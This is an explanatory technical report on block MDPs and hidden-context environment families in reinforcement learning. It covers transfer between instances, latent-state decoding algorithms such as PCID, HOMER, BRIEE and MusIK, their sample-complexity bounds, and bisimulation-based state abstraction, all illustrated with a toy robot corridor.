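# Block MDPs and Hidden Context: State Representations That Transfer Across Families of Environments

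## Environment families and what it means to transfer between them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward. The agent might play a game, control a robot arm, or pick the next page a website shows. Much of the field's classic work tests an agent in the same environment it trained in. The agent often does badly when the background, the friction of the floor or the place of the goal changes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes policies that fail when the only change is the random seed that sets the starting conditions.

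A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an environment in reinforcement learning. In a block MDP, the agent receives rich observations, such as camera images, and each observation can come from only one underlying state. A block contextual MDP adds a parameter, called the context, that differs between environments. Researchers use both models to study what an agent should extract from its observations so that what it learns in a few environments still holds in others.

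### States, actions, rewards and what the agent sees

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

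A policy $\pi$ is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. Its value function gives the reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows the policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The discount makes late rewards worth less than early ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

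Often the agent cannot observe the state directly, and the state is then called latent. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and an emission function, which produces an observation from a state. One observation may fit many latent states, so the agent may need to remember earlier observations and actions to choose good actions. Murphy's example is an image of a door, which could belong to many places in a building.

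In a toy example, a robot starts in cell 3 of a five-cell corridor, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Entering cell 5, the goal, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward. At each step, a camera image shows the robot which cell it is in and what colour the walls are. The robot has two buttons, A and B. Under the standard wiring, A moves it one cell to the right and B moves it one cell to the left. A press that would drive it into an end wall leaves it where it is.

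Corridors like this one can vary. The walls may be red, blue or green. The floor may be slippery, so that a press sometimes fails to move the robot. The wires may be swapped, so that A goes left and B goes right. These corridors form an environment family, a set of environments that share some structure and differ in a stated way. Each corridor is one instance. The latent state is the robot's cell, and the observation is the image. Nobody tells the robot about the floor or the wiring, and no single image shows either.

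### What can differ between instances

Wall colour changes only the observations. It doesn't affect the robot's position, what each button does or the reward, so the best button in each cell stays the same. An agent that could identify its cell from the image and ignore the colour would have nothing new to learn in a corridor with yellow walls.

The floor and the wiring both change the dynamics, so the same press in the same cell can lead somewhere else. Slipperiness varies by degree, and heading for the goal is right on both dry and wet floors, whereas swapped wiring reverses what the robot should do. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, compare this reversal to a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way, where trying harder does not help. In their benchmark, some simulated bodies vary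 in mass or friction, while in others a hidden factor inverts or swaps the motor commands.

Rewards can also differ, usually because the goal does. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) describes an empty grid in which the goal is to the agent's right in one instance and to its left in another. The agent's actions move it the same way in both instances, but different moves lead to reward. In the corridor family, the goal is always in cell 5; moving it to cell 1 would be a change of this kind.

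Kirk and colleagues add variation in the starting state, for instance a robot that begins in cell 2. This was the most common kind of variation in the 55 test environments they catalogued, of which 42 varied the state, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the rewards alone. This is largely because changing a simulator's appearance is easier than making its physics adjustable. As a result, the evidence on transfer leans towards changes in appearance. By contrast, in CARL, the benchmark library that Benjamins and colleagues built, 99% of the 145 adjustable features affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward.

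### Two meanings of "context"

Whatever distinguishes one instance from another is called its "context", a term that can mislead readers of the original papers. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines context as a hidden parameter that sets the dynamics and rewards and does not change during an episode. The paper's motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender or location. The site does not know these things about a new visitor and has to infer them from the pages the visitor opens.

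*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019), which named the block MDP, uses "context" to mean the observation. Its "context space" is the set of possible images, and its "context-emission function" produces an image from a latent state. The paper's assumption that each context determines its state therefore means that the image reveals the robot's cell. Under the other meaning of "context", the assumption would be that the wiring reveals the robot's cell, which makes no sense.

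Both usages are related to the contextual bandit, a simpler problem in which the agent sees some information before each choice and its choices do not affect what comes next. Hallak and colleagues say they borrowed the word "context" from there, but they use it for something the agent may never see, rather than something it sees at every step. In this report, "context" always means the parameter, such as the slipperiness of the floor, and "observation" means what the agent receives. A hidden context is one that the agent is never told and can at most infer.

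The context also stays fixed within an episode unless stated otherwise. Biedenkapp (2026) objects to this simplification in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that many relevant conditions drift while the agent acts, sometimes because of its actions, as a robot's battery charge does.

### Zero-shot, few-shot, inside and outside the range

Experimenters measure transfer by splitting a family into training instances, where the agent can practise, and test instances, which it encounters only afterwards. Procgen is a widely used suite of video games with computer-generated levels. In the standard protocol that Kirk and colleagues describe, the agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels and is then scored on the full range of levels.

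Zero-shot transfer is an agent's performance in an unseen instance with no update to its weights, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts. The agent can still adapt. Kirk and colleagues let the policy depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, so a robot that presses A, finds itself in cell 2 and switches to B is still performing zero-shot. But they score only the return within a single episode, so what the robot learns about the wiring can improve its score only if the robot uses it before that episode ends.

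Few-shot transfer allows a handful of episodes in the new instance. It is the usual setting of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks to adapt quickly to the next. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the "shot" $K$ as the number of episodes the agent may use to explore before its returns count. Setting $K = 0$ differs slightly from the zero-shot setting of Kirk and colleagues, because the score can add up returns from several episodes and the agent may keep its memory between them.

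The term "zero-shot RL" can also be misleading. In this setting, an agent first trains without any rewards, then receives a large dataset with reward labels for the new task and uses it to work out which of its behaviours fits. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it needs this data before it attempts the task. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that this approach is unsuited by design to zero-shot generalisation in the ordinary sense, where the agent must do well on its first attempt with no prior data.

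The difficulty of a test depends on where its contexts lie relative to the training contexts. Suppose the training corridors have floors on which between 10% and 30% of presses fail. A new floor at 20% requires interpolation, and one at 60% requires extrapolation. With more than one parameter, there is also a middle case. Kirk and colleagues imagine training instances in which friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. They call a test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has met both values in training but never together. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation.

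Wiring is either standard or swapped, with no values in between, so swapped wiring is entirely new to an agent trained only on standard wiring. Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation along such unordered factors as the hardest case. They see no reason to expect a standard method to handle it correctly without prior knowledge or a way to adapt.

Careful researchers report results for these cases separately. Benad and colleagues, for example, draw 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing interpolation and 20 for testing extrapolation. The three sets share no instances, and no learning updates are allowed during testing.

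### Why success in training does not show transfer

Many policies can do equally well on the training instances. If every training corridor has standard wiring, "always press A" is a perfect policy, but in a swapped corridor it sends the robot to cell 1 and keeps it there.

More variety in training does not fix this by itself. Suppose half the training corridors have swapped wires, and those happen to be the ones with blue walls. A policy that infers the wiring from the wall colour is then perfect in training, but it fails in the first blue corridor with standard wiring. A policy that tries a button and reacts to the result would handle that corridor. However, it gets slightly less reward in training because it sometimes wastes a press on finding out the wiring, so training reward favours the policy that transfers worse.

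Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the default version of Pendulum, a simple balancing task long regarded as solved. They then multiplied one physical parameter at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the starting angle or starting speed did not hurt the agent's performance, but changing gravity, the pendulum's length or its maximum speed hurt it badly. Part of this loss may come from the task itself, since some altered pendulums are harder, or even impossible, for any policy to balance. A fair comparison would therefore measure the agent against the best possible policy for each pendulum.

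That agent had trained on only one instance, so its brittleness is not very surprising. Grigsby and colleagues varied the range of environments an agent trained on. They used a grid world in which both the arrangement of the cells and the reward of each cell can change, and held out some arrangements and some reward functions for testing. Adding either kind of variety helped their meta-reinforcement learning agent, but closing the gap between training and test performance required a diverse mixture of both.

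Transfer also depends on what the agent receives as input. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained models to predict the next observation in one room of a four-room grid, then ran them unchanged in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. Models that received the agent's coordinates predicted worse in the new rooms, and their predictions worsened as the coordinates got further outside the training range. Models that received distances to nearby obstacles lost much less accuracy, and models that received both fell in between. The comparison favors the distances, because the experimenters chose them knowing that they barely change from room to room. It also measures prediction error, whereas an agent's user would care about reward. Still, the models had already learned the movement rules they needed, and whether that knowledge transferred depended heavily on the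 form in which they received the state.

A common summary measure is the generalisation gap, the average return on the training instances minus the average return on the test instances. The gap can mislead, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero by doing equally badly everywhere, and an easy test set can hide a failure to generalise. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging by test performance first and using the gap as a supplement.

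### How far apart are two instances?

The pendulum results also show that the size of a change in the context is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Doubling the length did harm, but doubling the starting speed had no effect. To make claims about transfer, we therefore have to compare what instances do, using the probability distributions over where the agent ends up.

The Wasserstein distance is one such measure. Treat each distribution as a pile of sand with a total mass of 1. The distance is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other:

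$$W(P, Q) = \min_{m} \sum_{x, y} m(x, y)\, d(x, y),$$

where $m(x,y)$ is the mass that travels from point $x$ to point $y$, $d(x,y)$ is how far apart the points are, and the minimum runs over all plans that turn $P$ into $Q$.

Suppose two points are 2 metres apart, and $P$ puts probability 0.9 on the left point and 0.1 on the right, while $Q$ puts 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right. The least movement that turns $P$ into $Q$ shifts a mass of 0.3 from left to right, so the Wasserstein distance is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. If the points were 20 metres apart, the distance would be 6, but a measure that compares only the probabilities would not change. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists the Wasserstein distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence among the standard choices for stating how far a real environment may differ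 from the assumed one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if $P$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $Q$. The Wasserstein distance stays finite in such a case, and is small if the outcomes lie close together.

The drawback is that someone has to supply $d$. This is easy for the cells of the corridor, since cell 3 is one step from cell 4, but hard for camera images. Compared pixel by pixel, an image of cell 3 with red walls may be closer to an image of cell 4 with red walls than to one of cell 3 with blue walls, even though only the cell matters for reaching the goal.

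## Block MDPs, where each observation reveals the latent state

Comparing images pixel by pixel misleads the robot because most of an image has nothing to do with the robot's cell. But every image shows the cell, and a person could tell from it where the robot is, whatever the lighting. The block MDP assumes that every observation reveals the latent state in this way, which here is the robot's cell.

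### The definition

Du and colleagues start with what is effectively a POMDP, with finitely many latent states and actions, a possibly infinite set of observations, and a fixed starting state. They write $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the latent transition function and $q(x \mid s)$ for the emission function.

Block MDPs add the condition that two different latent states never emit the same observation. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one per latent state. A function $f^*$, called the perfect decoder, maps each observation to the state that produced it. The corridor has five blocks. Block 3 holds every image the camera could take in cell 3, sharp or blurred, by day or by night.

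It follows that the agent needs no memory. The probability of the next observation depends only on the current observation and the action:

$$P(x' \mid x, a) = p\big(f^*(x') \mid f^*(x), a\big)\; q\big(x' \mid f^*(x')\big).$$

Suppose 20% of presses fail and 10% of images come out blurred. If the robot presses A in cell 3, the chance of a blurred image of cell 4 is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, regardless of which image of cell 3 it just received or what came before. This independence doesn't hold for Murphy's image of a door, because earlier images help identify the door.

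Observations in a block MDP are thus Markov states, but there are too many of them for classical exploration algorithms, which need a number of steps that grows with the number of states. A camera, for example, may never produce the same image twice. An agent that knew $f^*$ could work with five cells instead.

The emission function makes a fresh draw at every step. Wall colour can therefore change at random from step to step, but it can't stay fixed for an episode, because the first image would then help to predict the second beyond what the cell predicts. Adding colour to the latent state solves this problem, but with three colours it increases the number of latent states from 5 to 15. Du and colleagues point out that bisimulation, an older way of grouping states, lets irrelevant factors persist over time, which makes it more general in this respect.

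They also concede that disjoint blocks look like a severe assumption, but they argue that efficient learning is impossible without it if rewards can depend arbitrarily on the latent state.

### When one image is not enough

A photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not its velocity. The latent state has to include velocity, because a pendulum swinging left and one swinging right from the same angle will soon be in different places. Both can produce the same photograph, so their blocks overlap. The usual fix is frame stacking, which gives the agent the last few images as one observation. Two images taken a known time apart give the velocity.

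Objects that disappear from view are harder to capture in an observation. If a ball rolls behind a screen, a stack of the last four images shows it for only three more steps. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the video game Minecraft in which the observation is the history of every image so far. This history includes anything that past images have shown, but it can't reveal a ball that somebody put behind the screen before the episode began.

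Hidden wiring is like that second ball. Before the first press, the robot can't work out which way button A goes from any history of images. After one successful press, it can work this out from the two images and a record of the press. So if the wiring is part of the latent state, the block assumption fails at the first step, when the robot has to choose a button.

Stacking also has drawbacks. The decoder must handle a larger input, and consecutive stacks share images, so a speck of dust on the lens in one image appears in several observations in a row. Strictly speaking, this overlap violates the fresh-draw requirement, so the theorems below do not cover stacked observations.

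### Learning a decoder without labels

Nobody tells the robot which images belong to which cell, and an autoencoder can fail to discover the cells. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each observation into a short code and then reconstructs the observation from it. Misra and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. There are two latent states, and each observation is a string of bits in which the first bit gives the state and the others are coin flips. A one-bit code reconstructs the string just as well by storing a coin flip as by storing the state.

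Du and colleagues use the dynamics instead. Images of the same cell look different, but the robot arrives at the cell in the same ways. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the probability that the robot was in state $s$ and took action $a$ at the previous step. Multiplying this by the chance of then moving to $s'$ gives a weight $w(s,a)$ for each pair. Given that the robot is now in $s'$, the backward probability of having come from $(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the total weight $W$ of all pairs:

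$$w(s,a) = \nu(s,a)\,p(s' \mid s,a), \qquad b(s,a \mid s') = \frac{w(s,a)}{W}.$$

The list of these numbers over all pairs $(s,a)$ is the backward probability vector of $s'$.

In this example, the corridor has standard wiring and a floor on which 20% of presses fail. The robot starts in cell 3, so after one press it is in cell 2, 3 or 4. Suppose the data contain every combination of these three cells and the two buttons equally often, so that each has probability 1/6. The table gives the backward vectors of cells 3 and 4 after the second press.

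| Previous cell and button | Chance of moving to cell 3 | Chance of moving to cell 4 | Backward probability, now in cell 3 | Backward probability, now in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 3, B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4, A | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4, B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

A robot now in cell 4 most likely pressed A in cell 3, while a robot now in cell 3 most likely came from one side or the other. The absolute differences between the two vectors add up to about 1.47, out of a possible 2.

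Ordinary least-squares regression can estimate these vectors from images. For each recorded step, the target is a list of six numbers, with a 1 for the pair that came before and 0 elsewhere. The regression fits a function $g$ from the current image to such a list by minimising the squared error. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the targets, which for images of cell 3 is that cell's backward vector. The lighting in the image carries no information about how the robot got there, so the best prediction is the same for every image of cell 3.

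The targets contain the previous cell, which is also latent. Du and colleagues get around this by working forwards from the known starting state, one time step (or "level") at a time. Their algorithm, PCID (Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding), repeats four steps at each level:

1. It picks at random one of the policies it has already built for reaching the previous level's states, follows it, and then takes a random action. It records the decoded previous state, the action and the new observation.
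2. It fits $g$ by least squares, predicting the previous state and action from the new observation.
3. It clusters the outputs of $g$. Each cluster becomes a latent state, and the decoder assigns a new observation to the nearest cluster.
4. It counts transitions between decoded states and uses dynamic programming, which plans backwards from a target, to find a policy for reaching each new state.

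The clusters have no meaningful names. PCID might call cell 4 "state 2", which makes no difference to planning.

The result is a policy cover, a set of policies that includes, for each latent state, one that reaches it about as often as possible. Let $\mu(s)$ be the highest probability with which any policy reaches $s$. In an $\epsilon$-policy cover, each state $s$ has a policy that reaches it with probability at least $\mu(s) - \epsilon$. On a dry floor, the sequences AA, AB and BB form a perfect cover after two presses, since they lead to cells 5, 3 and 1. With a policy cover, the agent can run each policy in turn, find the rewards and plan for them, so much of this literature leaves rewards out of the exploration problem.

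### What the guarantee assumes and costs

PCID requires realizability, which means that for every way of assigning vectors to latent states, its class of candidate functions must include one that maps each observation to its state's vector. A class built on top of a set of candidate decoders meets this requirement if the set includes the perfect decoder.

It also needs separability, which means the backward vectors of any two states at the same level must differ by at least some margin $\gamma > 0$, measured as in the table with all previous pairs equally likely. Deterministic dynamics give the largest possible margin, $\gamma = 2$, because each state-action pair leads to only one next state, so no two states share a predecessor pair.

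When separability fails, PCID can merge states that need different actions. Suppose a lamp in the corridor comes on at random before each press, and the buttons swap effects while it is lit. "Cell 4, lit" and "cell 4, unlit" are then different latent states, because the same button has opposite effects in them. But the lamp is equally likely to come on whatever the robot did before, so the two states have identical backward vectors. PCID therefore merges them and must press the same button in both.

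Rarely visited states can also make it hard to tell their successors apart. Du and colleagues give an example with one action and two states at a level. The first state leads to either of two successors with probability 0.5 each, and the second leads to them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Transitions from the first state give no information for distinguishing the successors, so the robot needs data from the second. If even the best policy almost never reaches the second state, the robot cannot gather enough of that data.

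Both quantities appear in the sample complexity, the amount of experience that guarantees success. Let $M$ be the largest number of latent states at a level, $K$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $\mathcal{G}$ the class of candidate functions and $\mu_{\min}$ the value of $\mu(s)$ for the hardest state to reach. Up to logarithmic factors, the regression at each level needs

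$$\frac{(MK)^4 H}{\gamma^2\,\mu_{\min}^3\,\epsilon}\,\log|\mathcal{G}|$$

episodes. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies this by four, and halving $\mu_{\min}$ multiplies it by eight. The number of possible observations does not appear. With deterministic dynamics, the whole algorithm needs about $M^2K^2H\log|\mathcal{G}|$ episodes and returns a perfect cover.

Du and colleagues tested PCID on "combination locks" with $H$ levels, three states per level and four actions. In the two good states at each level, two actions keep the agent in good states and the other two send it to a dead end for the rest of the episode, where reward comes only at the final step. In the deterministic version, $2^H$ of the $4^H$ action sequences can earn reward, so random search needs exponentially many episodes. PCID received observations that mixed three bits encoding the state with $H$ random bits, while the two algorithms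 it was compared with received the latent state directly.

Despite that advantage, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here explored by taking random actions, could not solve locks of length 15 or more within 100,000 episodes. PCID solved much longer locks, using about five times as many episodes as a near-optimal algorithm that was given the latent state. The number of episodes PCID needed grew almost in proportion to $H$, which is better than the theory predicts.

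Perception was easy in this test because a linear function can recover the state bits. A second test added Gaussian noise to those bits, which made the blocks overlap and violated the assumption that each observation reveals the latent state. PCID still worked at noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.3, the linear version failed on the stochastic lock of length 40, and a version with small neural networks already failed at length 30.

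### Doing without separability

The algorithm HOMER, from Misra and colleagues, removes the separability condition and the fixed starting state. It trains a classifier to recognise fakes. Half of its examples are real transitions $(x, a, x')$. In the other half, $x'$ comes from a different recorded transition. The best possible classifier outputs

$$\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{p(s' \mid s,a) + \rho(s')},$$

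where $s$ and $s'$ are the latent states behind $x$ and $x'$, and $\rho(s')$ is the overall frequency of $s'$ in the data. In the slippery corridor above, cell 4 has frequency 0.2 after the second press, so a press of A in cell 3 followed by an image of cell 4 is real with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.8$.

HOMER's classifier must assign each observation one of a small number of labels. Observations that share a label when they appear as $x'$ have the same backward dynamics, so HOMER still merges "cell 4, lit" with "cell 4, unlit". Merging them doesn't harm exploration, because a policy that reaches one as often as possible does the same for the other. HOMER's policies take the image itself as input instead of the decoded state, so they can press different buttons depending on whether the lamp is lit.

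Misra and colleagues built a "diabolical" lock to test this. It has 10 actions, and each correct action sends the agent to one of two good states with equal probability. These states require different next actions. The dead end gives a small reward, which can steer the agent away from the correct path. At length 100, random play finds the full reward with probability $10^{-100}$. PCID failed at every length, as the lamp example suggests it would. PPO and A2C, two popular deep reinforcement learning methods, failed beyond length 3, but with a bonus for novel observations they solved lengths up to 25. Only HOMER solved every length up to 100, though the lock was designed to expose the other methods' weaknesses. The lock's observations also carry Gaussian noise, so observations from different states technically overlap, and HOMER's success is some evidence that it tolerates small violations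 of the block assumption.

HOMER's guarantee still requires every latent state to be reachable with reasonable probability. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, object that nobody can check this in advance, and their algorithm BRIEE doesn't require it. BRIEE trains two opposing learners. One searches for a function of the next observation that the current representation predicts badly, and the other improves the representation until it predicts that function well. The agent also gets a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in a decoded state, which draws it towards unexplored parts of the environment. BRIEE solved the diabolical lock up to length 100 with fewer episodes than HOMER.

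BRIEE's bound, however, has a worse dependence on accuracy. It grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ is now the reward the final policy may fall short by, so halving the permitted shortfall multiplies the bound by 16. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) improves this to $1/\epsilon^2$, the best possible rate, without a reachability condition. Its algorithm, MusIK, learns by predicting the agent's action from the observation at the time and another observation some steps later. It also uses a looser policy cover, which ignores states that no policy can reach with probability at least $\epsilon$, since such states can add little to the total reward.

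| Algorithm | What it learns to predict | Conditions on the latent dynamics | Growth with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCID | Previous state and action | Separable, reachable, fixed start | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| HOMER | Whether a transition is real | Reachable | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| BRIEE | Functions of the next observation chosen by an adversary | None | $1/\epsilon^4$ |
| MusIK | The agent's own action, from two observations | None | $1/\epsilon^2$ |

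These bounds describe how the number of samples needed grows in the worst case, and they are useless for predicting how many an algorithm will actually need. BRIEE's bound includes the number of actions to the power 14, which for the diabolical lock is $10^{14}$ before multiplying by any other factor. MusIK's bound includes the number of latent states to the power 13.

### Few samples can still mean a lot of computing

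Sample complexity counts episodes and ignores computing time. All these bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders. A class of neural networks with $n$ neurons has a size exponential in $n$, so its logarithm is manageable even though there are too many networks to try each one. The algorithms therefore assume an oracle, a subroutine that solves some supervised learning problem. In practice, researchers use gradient descent instead.

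Finding a good policy in a block MDP was already known to be at least as hard as ordinary regression, which means predicting a label from one observation. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) proved that exploration can be strictly harder, so regression may not be a strong enough oracle. Their proof relies on a problem from cryptography called learning parities with noise, in which the task is to find a secret set of positions in a bit string. Each example contains a random string and a label for whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but the label is sometimes wrong. Cryptographers believe that finding the secret set becomes very hard as the error rate approaches one half. Golowich and colleagues construct block MDPs in which regression is no harder than a low-noise version of this problem, while exploration is at least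 as hard as a high-noise version.

The gap in running time exceeds any fixed power of the number of states, actions, steps and $\log|\Phi|$, where $\Phi$ is the class of decoders. The result depends on the cryptographic assumption and concerns specially built families of block MDPs, with regression data that an agent in them could collect. A companion result, also under a cryptographic assumption, shows that no efficient algorithm can find a good policy for a given reward in general block MDPs using only this regression oracle. These limits do not apply to some special cases, such as deterministic dynamics, where PCID needs only regression on single observations.

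MusIK also relies on regression, but its regression takes two observations at once. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) shows that this kind of regression is necessary and sufficient for reward-free exploration in block MDPs when the agent learns by playing whole episodes. The paper calls it "two-context regression" ("context" again means observation), and the label depends on the latent states behind the pair of observations. HOMER's test for fake transitions also compares two observations. So an agent must be able to learn how two observations relate through the dynamics, because recognising one at a time is in general not enough.

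### The price of learning the blocks

A bound in $\log|\Phi|$ also assumes that prior knowledge has narrowed down the decoders. Without such knowledge, the class must contain all $S^n$ ways to assign $n$ possible observations to $S$ latent states, so $\log|\Phi|$ grows in proportion to $n$. Jedra, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* that the earlier guarantees are then no better than those for methods that ignore the block structure. They study how much this structure helps by itself.

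They consider data that an agent collected by acting at random for $T$ steps in total. Any reasonable clustering method will, on average, put at least roughly

$$n \exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{n}\, I\right)$$

observations into the wrong block, where $I$ measures how easily the data distinguish the latent states. If $I = 1$ and there are 10,000 images, then 10,000 steps leave about 3,700 errors, 50,000 steps leave about 67, and it takes about 92,000 steps to get down to one. Their algorithm, which makes a rough clustering from the transition counts and then refines it by likelihood, comes close to this limit.

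$I$ is zero only if two latent states have identical transitions out and proportional transitions in. It is nonzero for the lit and unlit versions of cell 4, since the same button leads to different places from each. The data therefore contain enough information to separate them, but PCID fails to do so because it uses only the transitions into each state.

An agent needs fewer steps to prepare for any possible reward if it knows that blocks exist. Jedra and colleagues show that the necessary number falls from the order of $n^2/\epsilon^2$ to $n/\epsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of possible observations. With 10,000 images, this is a 10,000-fold reduction.

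van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, split the cost of learning into two parts. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. For every algorithm there is a block MDP on which its regret over $T$ steps is at least of order

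$$\sqrt{AT} + n,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The first term is the cost of learning how latent states lead to one another, and it keeps growing, though ever more slowly. The second is the cost of learning which observations belong together, and the agent pays it once. Their own algorithm explores at random, clusters the observations, and then plans optimistically with the clusters it found. Its regret matches the lower bound in $n$ and $T$ up to logarithmic factors, where the best earlier bound had $n^2$ in place of $n$. It does worse than the lower bound in the number of latent states and the length of an episode.

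The matching result applies to environments where, from any latent state, each action leads to every latent state with comparable probability, so random exploration is enough. The corridor is outside this class because no press takes the robot from cell 1 to cell 5. The combination locks are also outside it.

### One emission function

If only the wall colour changes, the robot can keep what it learned about cells and buttons, but it may have to relearn which images belong to which cell.

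None of these theorems guarantees that a decoder will work under a new emission function. Du and colleagues, for example, bound its error on fresh images from the emission function that supplied the training data. Suppose a robot trains in corridors with red, blue or green walls, where cell 4 differs from cell 3 by a window. One decoder detects the window's shape, and another detects any patch brighter than the paint in those corridors. Both make no mistakes there, and both satisfy realizability. In a corridor with pale yellow walls, the second decoder labels every image as cell 4. More images from the old corridors would not help the robot choose between the decoders, since both give the same answer on every one. A guarantee for the yellow corridor needs an assumption relating its emission function to the ones the robot trained on. The definition of a block MDP doesn't supply this assumption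 because it includes only one emission function.

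## What a state representation must keep

A decoder that recovers the whole latent state can keep more than the task needs. For example, a wall colour that stays fixed for an episode is part of the latent state, so the perfect decoder separates cell 4 with red walls from cell 4 with blue walls. A robot heading for cell 5 doesn't need that distinction. If the decoder dropped it, whatever the robot learned about cell 4 with red walls would apply immediately when the walls were blue. Merging cell 3 with cell 4 is harder to justify, even though the best button is A in both.

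### Bisimulation

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that assigns each state to a group, and the agent treats all members of a group as one state. Observations in a block MDP, such as images, are Markov states, so $\phi$ can act on them directly.

Bisimulation is a test of whether a grouping has thrown away anything that matters. It began in the theory of concurrent programs, and Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) gave the standard version for MDPs, which Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, restate. A grouping is a bisimulation if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

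$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad P(G \mid s_1,a) = P(G \mid s_2,a),$$

where $P(G \mid s,a)$ is the total probability of landing anywhere in $G$. The two states may lead to different next states, provided those lie in the same groups with the same probabilities. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) call a function $\phi$ with this property a model-irrelevance abstraction. The groups then form a smaller MDP with exact rewards and transitions of its own.

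Take the corridor with a dry floor, standard wiring and two wall colours, and suppose the camera produces one image for each cell and colour. That makes ten observations. To find the groups, start from the rewards and split until the test holds:

1. Only a press of A in cell 4 earns a reward, so the two images of cell 4 form one group and the other eight images form another.
2. Pressing A in cell 3 leads to the cell-4 group, which no press in cell 1, 2 or 5 does. The two images of cell 3 split off.
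3. Pressing A in cell 2 leads to the cell-3 group, so cell 2 splits off.
4. Pressing A in cell 1 leads to the cell-2 group, whereas in cell 5 the episode is over. Those two cells separate.

The ten observations now form five groups of two. The red and blue images of a cell stay together because they always lead to the same groups. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm of this kind, adapted from methods for shrinking automata, that finds the coarsest valid refinement of any starting partition.

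The grouping must be the coarsest one because putting every state in its own group also passes the test, as Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Ten groups of one image each would be a bisimulation of the corridor, but nothing learned between red walls would carry over to blue ones.

Stopping after the first split would give a representation that predicts the next reward perfectly but doesn't distinguish cell 3 from cell 1. The same problem arises in CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues note that the cart's position and the pole's angle suffice to predict the reward, but that predicting the return also requires both velocities. A pole that leans five degrees and is falling earns the same reward now as one that leans five degrees and is swinging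 back up, but their expected rewards a few steps later are very different.

### Coarser groupings and how they fail

If the robot only needs to know which button to press, cells 1 to 4 could share a group, since A is best in each. Walsh, Li and Littman compare five kinds of abstraction, from bisimulation down to this one, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. In the table, an action's value is the return from taking it and then following the policy in question. "Planning" means computing a policy from the merged states alone.

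| What merged states have in common | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of moving to each group (model-irrelevance) | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The optimal value of every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| A best action and its value | Optimal | May not settle, but its preferred actions are optimal |
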